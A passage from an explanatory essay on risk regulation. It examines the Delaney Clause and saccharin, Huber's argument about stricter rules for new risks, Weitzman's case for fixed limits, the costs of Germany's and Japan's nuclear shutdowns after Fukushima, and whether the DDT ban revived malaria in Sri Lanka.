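Later research mostly supported that decision. According to OEHHA, a California agency that assesses health hazards, the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't apply to people, whose urine is different. The US government took saccharin off its list of likely carcinogens in 2000, although federal advisers had voted 4 to 3 against the change in 1997. *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, from the consumer group CSPI, argued that studies in animals and people still pointed to cancer. If the prevailing view is right, the ban would have prevented no cancers. But Congress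 didn't know that in 1977 and was responding to voters who didn't want to lose diet soda.

The clause can still produce a ban that the FDA considers pointless. Petrie-Flom Center's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains that a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". In 1990 the FDA refused to approve Red No. 3 for cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats, but candy makers went on using it for decades. When FDA (2025) withdrew approval for food, it stated that the rats' cancers came from a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence didn't support claims of a danger to people. An agency may therefore ban something that doesn't alarm it because a law written by an earlier generation requires the ban.

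However, critics can exaggerate the clause's importance. Merrill counted 14 food ingredients that the FDA banned between the early 1950s and 1977 because they caused cancer in animals, and the agency expressly invoked the clause for only three of them.

### Stricter rules for new risks

Huber argues that American law treats new dangers more harshly than old ones. For old dangers, such as dust in a cotton mill, an agency usually sets a standard and has to show that the standard is needed. For new ones, such as an untested food additive, the maker has to prove that the product is safe to get permission to sell it. If the evidence is unclear, the old product stays on sale while the new one is refused approval, which can work as a ban even though nobody has shown that the new product is dangerous.

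Two workplace safety cases show how much the law protects existing risks from regulation. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected a strict limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the workplace regulator hadn't shown that the risk was significant. In 1981 it upheld a standard for cotton dust that the regulator expected to leave 15 percent of textile workers with lung disease, since a stricter one would have threatened the industry.

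The cost of testing can also keep a safe product off the market. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker won't apply for approval.

Agencies often can't compare a new product with the one it would replace. The FDA spent ten years on the sweetener aspartame and had to judge its safety in isolation, so evidence that it was safer than saccharin wouldn't have been enough. The FDA also banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, and it had no power to consider that glass bottles sometimes exploded. Huber writes that exploding glass bottles injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived.

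Huber doubts that dread explains this double standard, because old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. He thinks politicians are responding to complaints. People protest when they lose a product they already use, but people who would have used a new one don't know what they are missing. His explanation fits the saccharin case well. The pattern also resembles the behavior of the shoppers in the last section who demanded far more money to accept an added injury than they would pay to avoid one.

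Huber's conclusion that new products are almost always safer than the old ones is much weaker. Thalidomide and asbestos insulation were once new products. Refusing a new product also has an advantage over banning an old one, because nobody depends on the new one yet. But Huber does show that an agency can't know whether its refusal raised net risk if it never looks at the old product.

### Who gains from a ban

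In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists made the moral case for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day.

A ban can benefit a product's rivals more than tighter rules would, because it gives them the whole market. Strict rules for newcomers can also benefit established competitors. Huber cites the economist Robert Crandall's suggestion that older industrial states in the northern United States favoured tough standards for new factories because these slowed the growth of competitors in the south.

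A rival's profit from a ban is a reason to check where the evidence for the ban came from. It doesn't show that the ban is wrong, since makers of safer products gain from good bans too. Evidence against a ban needs the same check. Negin reports that after the Alar affair, food companies ran a publicity campaign to convince journalists that the danger had been a hoax. One of the scare's most prominent critics led a group that took money from Uniroyal.

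### Why bans last

Bans are often harder to reverse than to impose. A government can close a plant with one decision, but to reopen it the owner needs trained staff, suppliers and a licence, which may be gone by then. Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power became harder to undo with every reactor that closed.

A ban can also cut off the evidence that might overturn it. Companies have little reason to pay for tests of something they can't sell, and researchers can't study a product's effects on users if no one uses it. Congress kept saccharin legal, so researchers could still study the people who used it. One argument for removing it from the government's list of carcinogens was that people had used it for decades with no rise in cancer rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

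Politicians who imposed a ban don't like to admit a mistake, and whoever lifts it will take the blame if anything goes wrong afterwards. Companies that make the substitute will also defend the ban. Public fear can last for years. According to Kuran and Sunstein, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem in 1987, nine years after the Love Canal emergency.

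Milder rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Saccharin's warning label lasted until 2000. The EPA classed saccharin as hazardous waste until 2010, although companies had petitioned in 2003 for a change, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010). But people could still buy saccharin under those rules.

### When a ban is the better tool

A ban's permanence can also be useful, because companies will spend money to develop a substitute if they are sure the old product is finished. If they expect the government to give in, they may spend the money on lawyers instead. Huber notes that a company facing a new standard gains from every year of delay, and that a good lawyer may be able to delay it forever. A ban should therefore be compared with the safety rule a government would actually enforce, which may be much weaker than the one it announces.

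The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known economic argument for a fixed limit in 1974. He compared fixing the quantity of something harmful with charging a fee for each unit, when officials don't know what compliance will cost. Fixing the quantity works better if damage rises steeply as the quantity grows.

Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, and anything above that poisons a town's water and does $50 million of damage. Officials can charge factories $10,000 a tonne or limit them to 90 tonnes in total. If cutting emissions is cheap, the fee will reduce them to 70 tonnes. If it is expensive, many factories will pay the fee, and emissions will reach 110 tonnes. If both cases are equally likely, the expected damage under the fee is $25 million a year. The limit keeps the lake safe in either case. When cutting emissions is expensive, getting from 110 tonnes down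 to 90 might cost the factories $1 million, far less than the $50 million of damage it prevents.

Now suppose there is no threshold, and each tonne does $10,000 of damage. If cleaning up is expensive, the limit still makes the factories spend $1 million to prevent 20 tonnes that would have done only $200,000 of damage, so the fee is better here.

Weitzman's argument supports a firm limit, which needn't be zero. A ban makes sense if even a tiny amount could cause a disaster, or if nobody can enforce a higher limit. If the factories secretly emit 15 percent more than the 90 tonnes they report, the true figure is 103.5 tonnes, enough to poison the lake. Officials who can't measure emissions well have to set the limit lower to be safe. If they can't measure emissions at all, they may have to ban the chemical, because it's easier for an inspector to check whether a factory uses it than how much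 it releases. Companies can still get around a ban by switching to a closely related chemical that the law doesn't name.

### Telling a reasoned ban from a panicked one

Speed is a poor guide. Officials who suspend a product for two weeks while they investigate may be acting sensibly, and the EPA took ten years to produce an asbestos ban that ignored the main alternatives. The record of the decision is more informative, and a few things in it are worth looking for:

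- **Alternatives.** Officials should have estimated what a marginal measure would achieve and what people would use instead. If they only described how terrible the danger was, they may have neglected its probability.
- **A threshold.** They should be able to name a probability, or a finding, that would have led them to a different decision. The Delaney Clause fails this test by design, since no dose is small enough to matter.
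- **New information.** A frightening event justifies a new policy if it changes the best estimate of the risk. The leaked chromosome study at Love Canal set off an evacuation before anyone had checked it.
- **Consistency.** It is a bad sign if the same agency tolerates a similar and larger danger, as the FDA did with aflatoxin, unless it can explain the difference. (The FDA could explain part of it, because manufacturers can leave out saccharin and can't entirely keep out mould.)
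- **A way back.** A ban that officials impose under uncertainty should come with research and a date for review. Congress gave in to angry dieters over saccharin, but it did order studies and set an eighteen-month limit on its own intervention.

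## Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, one of the largest earthquakes on record sent a tsunami into Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, causing reactors to melt down. Four days later, Germany took eight of its reactors offline. Japan had stopped all of its reactors within 14 months. Both countries then burned more fossil fuel than they would have otherwise, and economists have estimated how many people died as a result. Nobody produced estimates of this quality for asbestos brakes or Alar. The evidence that fear caused the shutdowns is weaker, especially for Germany, which a decade before the accident had already planned to give up nuclear power.

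### A policy older than the accident

Germans had been protesting at reactor sites since the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in Ukraine reached much of the country. In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government under Gerhard Schröder, which banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022. It settled the plan with the reactors' owners on June 11, 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026). Nuclear power then supplied roughly a quarter of German electricity.

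In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition let Germany's newest reactors run longer, so that the last would close in the 2030s. The Fukushima accident happened only months later. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks, and the government suspended the extension almost immediately. It took the eight older reactors offline for testing, and none of them restarted. By May it had returned to a version of the plan from before the extension, with 2022 as the final date.

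| Date of closure | Reactors closed | Capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 2015 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1.4 |
| December 2021 and April 2023 | 6 | 8.1 |

The last three reactors ran a few months past the deadline, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The timing is good evidence that alarm drove the decisions of March 2011, because four days is too short to learn much about German reactors from an accident in Japan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) point out in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that nothing about the economics or environmental effects of German nuclear power had changed. The government could also have taken a smaller step by restarting whichever of the eight reactors passed their tests.

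Alarm over Fukushima led Germany to cancel an extension and close some reactors early, but Schröder's government had already decided on a phase-out in calmer times. Under the 2001 plan, the oldest reactors would presumably have closed first, so some of the eight would have shut within a few years anyway. Only part of the harm from the phase-out can therefore be blamed on the panic of 2011.

The earlier decision may also have come from fear, though fear that built up more slowly. Chernobyl certainly made nuclear power a bigger issue in German politics. Yet when SINUS-Institut, a German research firm, ran a survey with YouGov for the disaster's fortieth anniversary, 53 percent of Germans who had heard of Chernobyl said it had not changed their basic view of nuclear power. People's memories of their own opinions are unreliable after forty years, but the result fits a country that was already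 divided over nuclear power in the 1970s. The theory that the government acted out of fear after Fukushima works best as an explanation of the phase-out's timing.

### Simulating a Germany that kept its reactors

To estimate the closures' effects, Jarvis and colleagues had to compare Germany with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors running. They began with a simple comparison of the twelve months before and after March 15, 2011, matching hours with similar electricity demand after subtracting wind and solar output, which depends on the weather. After the closures, nuclear plants produced about 5 gigawatt-hours less in an average hour. Hard coal plants produced 2 to 3 more, and gas plants produced about 2 more, rising to 6 when demand was very high. Plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, added about 1 when demand was low.

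This method works for a year but not for seven. Coal became much cheaper between 2011 and 2015 and gas more expensive, so coal plants would have run more in any case. Older plants also closed and new ones opened. Plants that burn the same fuel can also do very different amounts of harm, depending on their filters and how many people live nearby, so the economists needed estimates for each plant.

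The economists had hourly records for individual plants only from 2015 to 2017. They used these records, about 4.5 million observations, to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicted how hard each plant would run each hour, based on demand, weather, fuel costs, the availability of other plants and the plant's own characteristics. They treated each border connection as another power plant that "produced" electricity when Germany imported it.

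They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017. The first run used the actual conditions. The second assumed the closed reactors had kept operating at an average of 80 percent of capacity, which left less demand for other sources to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

The closures removed an average of 53.2 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 billion of these, net imports 10.2 billion, gas 8.3 billion, and lignite most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4 percent.

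On data not used to train it, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in how hard plants ran from hour to hour, and 93 percent of the variation in their yearly averages. The yearly averages matter more here because the harm from smoke builds up over time. The method has two weaknesses. The economists could not calculate standard errors, so the margin of error is unknown. They also trained the model on years when at least eight reactors had already closed, then used it to estimate how plants ran before 2015. To check the predictions, they compared them with readings from nearby air pollution monitors, and the relationship between output and pollution looked similar in the early and late years.

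### From smoke to deaths

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which people breathe in. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how much extra fuel each plant burned and multiplied it by that plant's reported emissions per unit of fuel. They found that German power plants' emissions of all three pollutants rose by about 12 percent. To estimate the resulting deaths, they relied mainly on estimates of the harm from roughly 400 of Europe's largest coal plants, matching each German plant to the nearest of these. They estimated more than 1,100 extra deaths a year, about four-fifths of them from hard coal.

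Those estimates of harm came from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign against coal power, so the economists' second method is a useful check. They measured how pollution at monitors near each plant rose with its output, then applied results from European health studies, in which mortality was 7 percent higher for every extra 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Counting only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, they estimated damage of $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. That is about 540 deaths a year at the $7.9 million they used as the value of preventing one death.

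Jarvis and colleagues call the two results remarkably consistent, but one is about twice the other. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and accounts better for how smoke travels. Smoke drifts well beyond 20 kilometres, so the lower figure probably leaves out some deaths. Still, the evidence supports a range of 500 to 1,100 deaths a year better than it supports 1,100 alone.

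The 2019 working paper adds up the yearly cost as follows.

| Effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage from carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of producing and importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower risk of accidents and less waste | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **about 12** |

The version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 under the same title has a much lower total, between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Air pollution deaths are still the largest part, but the abstract doesn't say how many there were. Anyone quoting the 1,100 deaths should therefore cite the working paper and not pair them with the published range.

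The working paper includes a test that values preventing a death at only $3 million, close to the lowest figure the researchers had seen for Germany. The total cost falls to $6.4 billion, but the number of deaths stays the same.

### How likely would an accident have to be?

The phase-out also reduced the risk it targeted. Earlier studies had estimated the cost of nuclear accidents and waste at between €1 and €4 per megawatt-hour of electricity. Using $3, Jarvis and colleagues valued this benefit of the closures at $0.2 billion a year. When they assumed a cost ten times higher, the benefit grew to $2 billion, still far below the cost of the phase-out.

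They also calculated a break-even probability. They assumed that without the phase-out the last reactors would have closed in 2032 instead of 2022, and that the phase-out would cost $12 billion a year for 21 years from 2011, or about $250 billion in total. The highest estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident are around $750 billion. For the phase-out to pay for itself, the chance of one such accident in Germany over those 21 years would have to be at least one in three.

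The real chance was much smaller. The economists cite an estimate that an accident at least as bad as Fukushima has an even chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average reactor, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was about 0.4 to 1 percent. German reactors were probably safer than average, which would make the chance lower.

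The one-in-three figure is too high in one respect, because the yearly cost would fall as Germany burned less coal. As a rough guide to how much this could matter, the 2022 range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year gives a break-even probability of about 10 to 25 percent at the 2017 exchange rate. That is still at least ten times the highest estimate of the actual probability.

Someone who especially dreads nuclear accidents could still prefer the phase-out. But if the chance of an accident were 1 percent, they would have to count the loss from one about ten times as heavily as the same loss from smoke, even at the bottom of the published range, and about 33 times as heavily on the working paper's figures. An accident in crowded Germany could be worse than Fukushima, but by the same arithmetic, the loss would have to be at least ten times the highest estimate for Fukushima to justify the phase-out.

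### Coal output hardly changed

Official statistics seem to contradict this. German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity grew from 52.1 to 112.5 gigawatts and net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. Defenders of the phase-out can fairly say that Germany closed ten reactors without burning more coal than before.

The economists claim that coal power would have fallen if Germany had kept its reactors. Their simulation assumes that Germany would still have built the same amount of new wind and solar power, which would have replaced coal instead of part of the lost nuclear output. The estimate therefore depends on how much wind and solar Germany would have built without the shutdowns, which nobody can observe.

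The phase-out probably sped up the growth of renewables a little. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables' share of electricity from 30 to 35 percent. Jarvis and colleagues reran their simulation assuming that, without the phase-out, Germany would have kept the lower target and so had about 30 terawatt-hours a year less renewable power by 2017. This reduced the estimated yearly cost of the phase-out from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion, and the estimated cost of air pollution deaths from $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion.

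Critics could say that this test is too narrow. Many of the same people campaigned against nuclear power and for wind and solar, and the promise to close reactors may have held together support for the whole programme. If so, the phase-out deserves credit for more than a change in a target. But to cancel the harm completely, it would have to have added about as much renewable power as the nuclear power Germany gave up, which averaged about 53 terawatt-hours a year. The argument also only works if voters would have refused to build the same wind farms to replace coal, which cannot be tested with power-plant data.

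The evidence from the first twelve months is harder to dismiss. Nobody could build many extra wind farms that quickly, and coal and gas plants produced more electricity than before the closures at the same level of demand.

The climate figure is less certain than the health figure. European power companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the European Union limits the number of permits, so extra emissions in Germany may have forced cuts elsewhere. But removing climate damage altogether would lower the working paper's total by only $1.8 billion, and the permit limit did not protect people living near German power stations from the coal smoke.

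*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 paper that also uses hourly electricity data, covers all 17 reactors. It estimates that without the closures Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths, nearly 55,900 severe illnesses and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. If those totals cover 2011 to 2023, they average a little under 500 deaths and about 19 million tonnes a year, compared with 1,100 deaths and 36 million tonnes a year in the 2019 working paper.

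The 2025 paper has the same weak point as the earlier one. It calculates that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 percent of German electricity in 2023 if the reactors had stayed open, compared with the actual 46.9 percent. The 20-point difference is nearly as large as nuclear power's whole share before 2011, so the result is plausible only if wind and solar would have grown almost as fast alongside the reactors.

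These studies find that the phase-out raised net risk, but their estimates of the increase differ by a factor of about two. The phase-out also cost the owners of the nuclear plants about $1.6 billion a year in profits, while lignite and hard coal plants earned $0.7 billion more. The four companies that owned the reactors opposed the phase-out, but they also owned many of the fossil fuel plants, which may have softened their opposition.

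### Colder homes in Japan

Japan lost a far larger share of its electricity than Germany did. Nuclear power fell from over 30 percent of the supply to zero by May 2012. Companies restarted old, often idle power stations and imported coal, gas and oil to run them. Fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 percent of the electricity supply in four years, and the government estimated that replacing nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 percent of the country's income.

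The German research is about people breathing smoke from the fuels that replaced nuclear power. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) studies people in Japan who used less electricity, the part of the net-risk formula that is easiest to forget. Most Japanese homes are heated with electric air conditioners. If electricity becomes more expensive, people may heat less, and cold rooms are dangerous, particularly for the old and the ill.

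In each of Japan's ten electricity regions, a single company sold power to households and needed the government's permission to raise prices. Prices therefore jumped at different times in different regions, depending on when the government approved a request rather than on household demand. This helped the economists separate the effect of prices from other changes after the earthquake, such as energy-saving campaigns. The size of the increase depended on how much nuclear power a region had lost and what its company burned instead.

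| Region | Nuclear share of electricity before 2011 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Neidell and colleagues collected monthly figures from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, home to 28 percent of the population. They found that households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price rise, and cut it most in winter. They also measured how death rates changed with temperature, sorting the hours of each month into eight bands from below freezing to above 30°C. Very cold weather raised the death rate, and raised it more where electricity had become more expensive, as you would expect if people were heating their homes less.

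"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that higher electricity prices after Japan's nuclear shutdown caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014. Scaled up to the whole population, that is more than 4,500. The paper compares this with a projection that radiation from the Fukushima accident would eventually kill about 130 people.

The scaled-up number depends on the assumption that the rest of Japan responded as the big cities did. But more people in the colder north heat with kerosene or gas, and price rises varied from region to region. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its prices still rose by 14 percent. Oil was expensive in those years, so some of the increase elsewhere, and some of the deaths linked to it, would probably have happened without the shutdown. Even half of the national estimate would still be more than 2,000 deaths, and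 the estimate leaves out anyone killed by smoke from the extra coal and oil.

The 130 projected radiation deaths exclude people who died because of the evacuation, including frail patients whom rescuers moved out of hospitals. Counting them would raise the accident's toll considerably. They don't count as deaths from the shutdown in the comparison, since the evacuation had already happened when the other reactors stopped.

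They and the 130 can't count as lives saved by the shutdown either, because closing the remaining reactors could only prevent a future accident. If a second Fukushima had been certain to happen between 2011 and 2014 unless Japan stopped its reactors, it would have had to kill more than 4,500 people for the shutdown to break even on deaths, based on the economists' national estimate. If the chance had been 1 in 10, it would have had to kill more than 45,000.

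Japan had better reasons for alarm than Germany. The accident had just shown that a Japanese plant could fail in a tsunami, and officials did not yet know how many others would, so it was reasonable to stop reactors and inspect them. The harm came from leaving most of them off for years while electricity prices rose. The government could have reduced the risk from higher prices directly, for example by subsidizing winter heating for old people, just as Germany could have required better filters on the coal plants that replaced its reactors.

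Japan never lost the option of going back, and a reactor on the island of Kyushu restarted in August 2015.

### Germans change their minds

In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81 percent of people in Germany supported the phase-out. In spring 2023, just before the last reactors closed, a YouGov poll found that about two-thirds of Germans opposed the closure, according to oEnergetice.cz's *German chancellor*. In March 2025, another firm surveyed 1,007 people for Verivox, a price comparison site, and 55 percent wanted to return to nuclear power while 36 percent did not, according to the German broadcaster DW. Of all respondents, 22 percent wanted to restart only the most recently closed reactors, and 32 percent wanted new ones.

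The polls asked different questions, so they don't track a single opinion over time. Someone could support a gradual phase-out in 2015 and still object to closing three working reactors during an energy crisis. But the swing is too large for the wording alone to explain.

Expensive energy seems to have been the countervailing risk that finally worried Germans. The phase-out had been causing pollution deaths since 2011, but four years later support for it was still above 80 percent. Opinion shifted after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared. People could see higher prices on their own electricity bills, while the harm from pollution was harder to notice. Jarvis and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that air pollution is less salient than a nuclear accident, partly because nobody can trace a particular death to a specific power plant.

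By 2023 the decision was mostly irreversible. Germany's three remaining reactors supplied only about 5 percent of its electricity, so a government that followed the polls and kept them running could have saved only a small part of the nuclear power the country had in 2010.

### Can Germany reverse the ban?

In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen that leaving nuclear power had been a strategic mistake. He also called the decision "irreversible" (Environment Africa Magazine, *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz*, 2026). His energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called the phase-out a "huge mistake" the same month (World Nuclear News, *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). Conflict with Iran was pushing up fuel prices at the time.

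Others think that Merz gave up too soon. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) called in March for the reactors to restart, and a Bundestag committee finished considering a motion by the party on May 20. In June a group of former nuclear plant managers wrote to Merz that the recently closed plants could run again. They relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association, which concluded that Germany could modernize up to 14 reactors if it stopped dismantling them and began preparing in January 2027. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported that on November 25 an expert council at the think tank R21 also called for a stronger role for nuclear power.

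The most obvious obstacle to a restart is that workers have removed all the fuel from the last reactors and partly dismantled them, so large sections would have to be rebuilt (Brussels Signal, 2026). Every month of dismantling adds to the cost. The restart report accepts this, but argues that even heavily dismantled plants could return for several more years. Both organizations behind the report favour nuclear power, so someone with less at stake should check its cost estimates.

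The law is another obstacle to restarting the plants. Parliament would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act, and the plants would need new permits and environmental reviews. According to NEI Magazine's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*, the Greens oppose any return to nuclear power, while Merz's Christian Democrats have proposed examining whether the newest reactors could technically restart but have offered no concrete plan.

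Even if Parliament changed the law, somebody would have to pay for a restart. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes the letter in which the former managers conceded that the operators have no interest in running reactors again under present rules. They argued that only nuclear law keeps other investors away. Reiche, a former energy manager, gave a different reason in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*, saying that companies would have to trust a decision to last longer than one legislative period and that the industry doubted it would.

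Investors have reason to doubt that a repeal of Germany's nuclear ban would last. The reactors' owners accepted a phase-out in 2001, won an extension in 2010 and lost it within months. A reactor has to run for many years to repay the cost of a restart, and another accident anywhere in the world could bring the protesters back. So a government that wants to undo a ban has to persuade investors that its successors won't restore it, which is harder than repealing the law.

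Germany still relies on substitutes for nuclear power. Rhein-Zeitung's *Unionsfraktionsvize will Kohlekraftwerke anwerfen* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sepp Müller, a senior Christian Democrat in parliament, proposed running the country's coal plants continuously until new gas plants were ready, because the war had made gas expensive.

Other countries have drawn different lessons from Germany's nuclear shutdown. Heatmap's *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that in 2024 a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist defended her country's plan to close its reactors by citing Germany as the model. On November 29, 2026, Spain's conservative parties, which favour nuclear power, won the general election, though housing and prices mattered more to voters than reactors. Spain's reactors are still running, so the next government can keep them open by cancelling the closure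 plan.

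## DDT: what was banned, and what happened to malaria

Critics of environmental rules often cite DDT as the clearest case of a ban that killed people. The insecticide protected Allied soldiers from malaria and typhus in the Second World War, and then millions of civilians. In the popular story, Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) frightened Americans about DDT's effects on wildlife, the United States banned it in 1972, the rest of the world followed, and malaria came back and killed millions.

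The American ban on DDT let health officials go on using it, and other countries kept spraying it, so most of the story that the ban brought malaria back is wrong. Sri Lanka, the most cited example, stopped spraying nine years before the ban. South Africa is a better example, because it gave up DDT under pressure from environmentalists and malaria surged.

### What the American order covered

US use of DDT was already falling before the ban, from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) attributes the fall to resistant insects, better substitutes, public worry and restrictions that began in 1969. About 86 percent of the remaining use was on cotton.

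In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, banned the use of DDT on cotton and almost all other crops from 31 December. His order still allowed it for disease control, quarantine and prescription treatments for body lice (EPA, 1972). He thought it unwise to leave health officials with only one or two chemicals to choose from. The law didn't apply to exports, and he repeated an earlier promise that the agency would not try to regulate "the felt necessities of other countries".

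The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, appealed against the public health exemption, and pesticide makers appealed against the ban. Both lost (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The last farm uses ended in April 1973 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use*, 1973).

Public alarm helped start the process, but the order followed three years of inquiry and doesn't look like panic. Ruckelshaus called the chance that DDT causes cancer remote and impossible to quantify, and relied more on evidence that it harmed fish and thinned the eggshells of some birds. He also overruled the official who had heard the evidence and recommended keeping every "essential" use.

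Unlike the agency's later asbestos ban, the order dealt with the substitute. Ruckelshaus expected most cotton growers to switch to methyl parathion, which breaks down faster than DDT but is far more poisonous to anyone who handles it carelessly. Four people had died when tobacco growers began using it. He delayed the ban for six months so that officials could train farm workers.

This is a risk transformation, since the ban reduced a long-term danger to wildlife and perhaps to the public but increased the danger of sudden poisoning for farm workers. Ruckelshaus argued that a grower shouldn't avoid the risk of his own negligence by exposing everyone else to DDT. The argument is weaker for hired workers, who don't choose the pesticide. He never estimated how many workers methyl parathion would poison, so we can't tell from his order whether the ban lowered net risk to people.

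### Spraying houses and breeding resistance

Malaria programmes use DDT differently from farmers. In indoor residual spraying, workers coat the inside walls and ceilings of houses with about 2 grams per square metre. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on a wall after biting someone, and the coating keeps killing them for months.

The spray often kills a mosquito only after it has bitten, but this still protects other people. The malaria parasite has to develop inside the mosquito, usually for ten days or more, before the mosquito can infect anyone. If 90 percent of mosquitoes normally survive each day, about 35 percent will live for ten days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 60 percent, only about 0.6 percent will.

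Resistance develops because a few mosquitoes have genes that let them survive the insecticide. The spray kills the others, and the survivors pass on those genes. Indoor spraying reaches only mosquitoes that enter houses, mostly females looking for blood. Insecticide sprayed on farms can drift or drain into the water where young mosquitoes live, so it also reaches males and mosquitoes that bite outdoors.

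Suppose 1 mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, and indoor spraying kills 30 percent of the rest in each generation. If resistance passes simply from parent to offspring, resistant mosquitoes will make up half the population after about 26 generations. If farm spraying raises the share killed to 80 percent, that takes only about 6. A ban on farm use can therefore help a malaria programme by keeping DDT effective for longer. The ban has to be local, though, because spraying cotton in Texas has no effect on mosquitoes in Africa.

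Resistance also shaped the World Health Organization's (WHO) plan to eradicate malaria in the 1950s. Mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT, so the planners expected it to work for only a limited time. Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014) explain in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* that, from the beginning, the plan was for countries to spray every house in malarial areas for about four years, stop once transmission had ended, and then find and treat any remaining cases.

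### Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1963

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, began spraying DDT in 1945. Malaria cases fell from 91,990 in 1953 to 17 in 1963, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012). Only six of the 17 people had caught malaria on the island. In April 1963 the government stopped spraying everywhere except around jungle areas.

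New cases appeared within months. Spraying resumed in the affected areas, but malaria kept spreading and became an epidemic in the late 1960s. WHO's *The story of Malaria-Free Sri Lanka* (2017) puts the peak at 538,000 reported cases in 1969, while Abeyasinghe and colleagues give an estimate of 1.5 million for 1967 and 1968 together.

Nobody had banned DDT. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* blames complacency, saying that officials disbanded many spraying teams when they thought they had almost beaten malaria. WHO agrees that spraying stopped too early, and also blames a shortage of money, poor monitoring in the jungle, unusual weather and people moving around the country. The government had also shortened the drug treatment that prevents relapses from 14 days to 5. Carson's book probably had little to do with any of this, because Sri Lanka had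 already cut back spraying in 1954, eight years before the book came out, and had to expand it again when cases rose.

Resistance probably didn't cause the epidemic either, although *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* repeats the common belief that it contributed heavily. DDT was still effective in tests in 1967 and 1968, according to *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*, and officials first detected resistance in 1969. Resistance better explains the next surge. After years of heavy DDT use in houses and fields, all the island's malaria mosquitoes showed resistance by 1974, and cases rose rapidly in several areas in 1974 and 1975.

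Sri Lanka fought the epidemic of the 1960s by bringing DDT back, and kept using it for several years after the American ban. It finished replacing DDT with another insecticide, malathion, in 1977, long after the epidemic had ended. *Multiple insecticide resistance mechanisms involving metabolic changes and insensitive target sites* gives environmental concerns as one reason for the change, alongside resistance.

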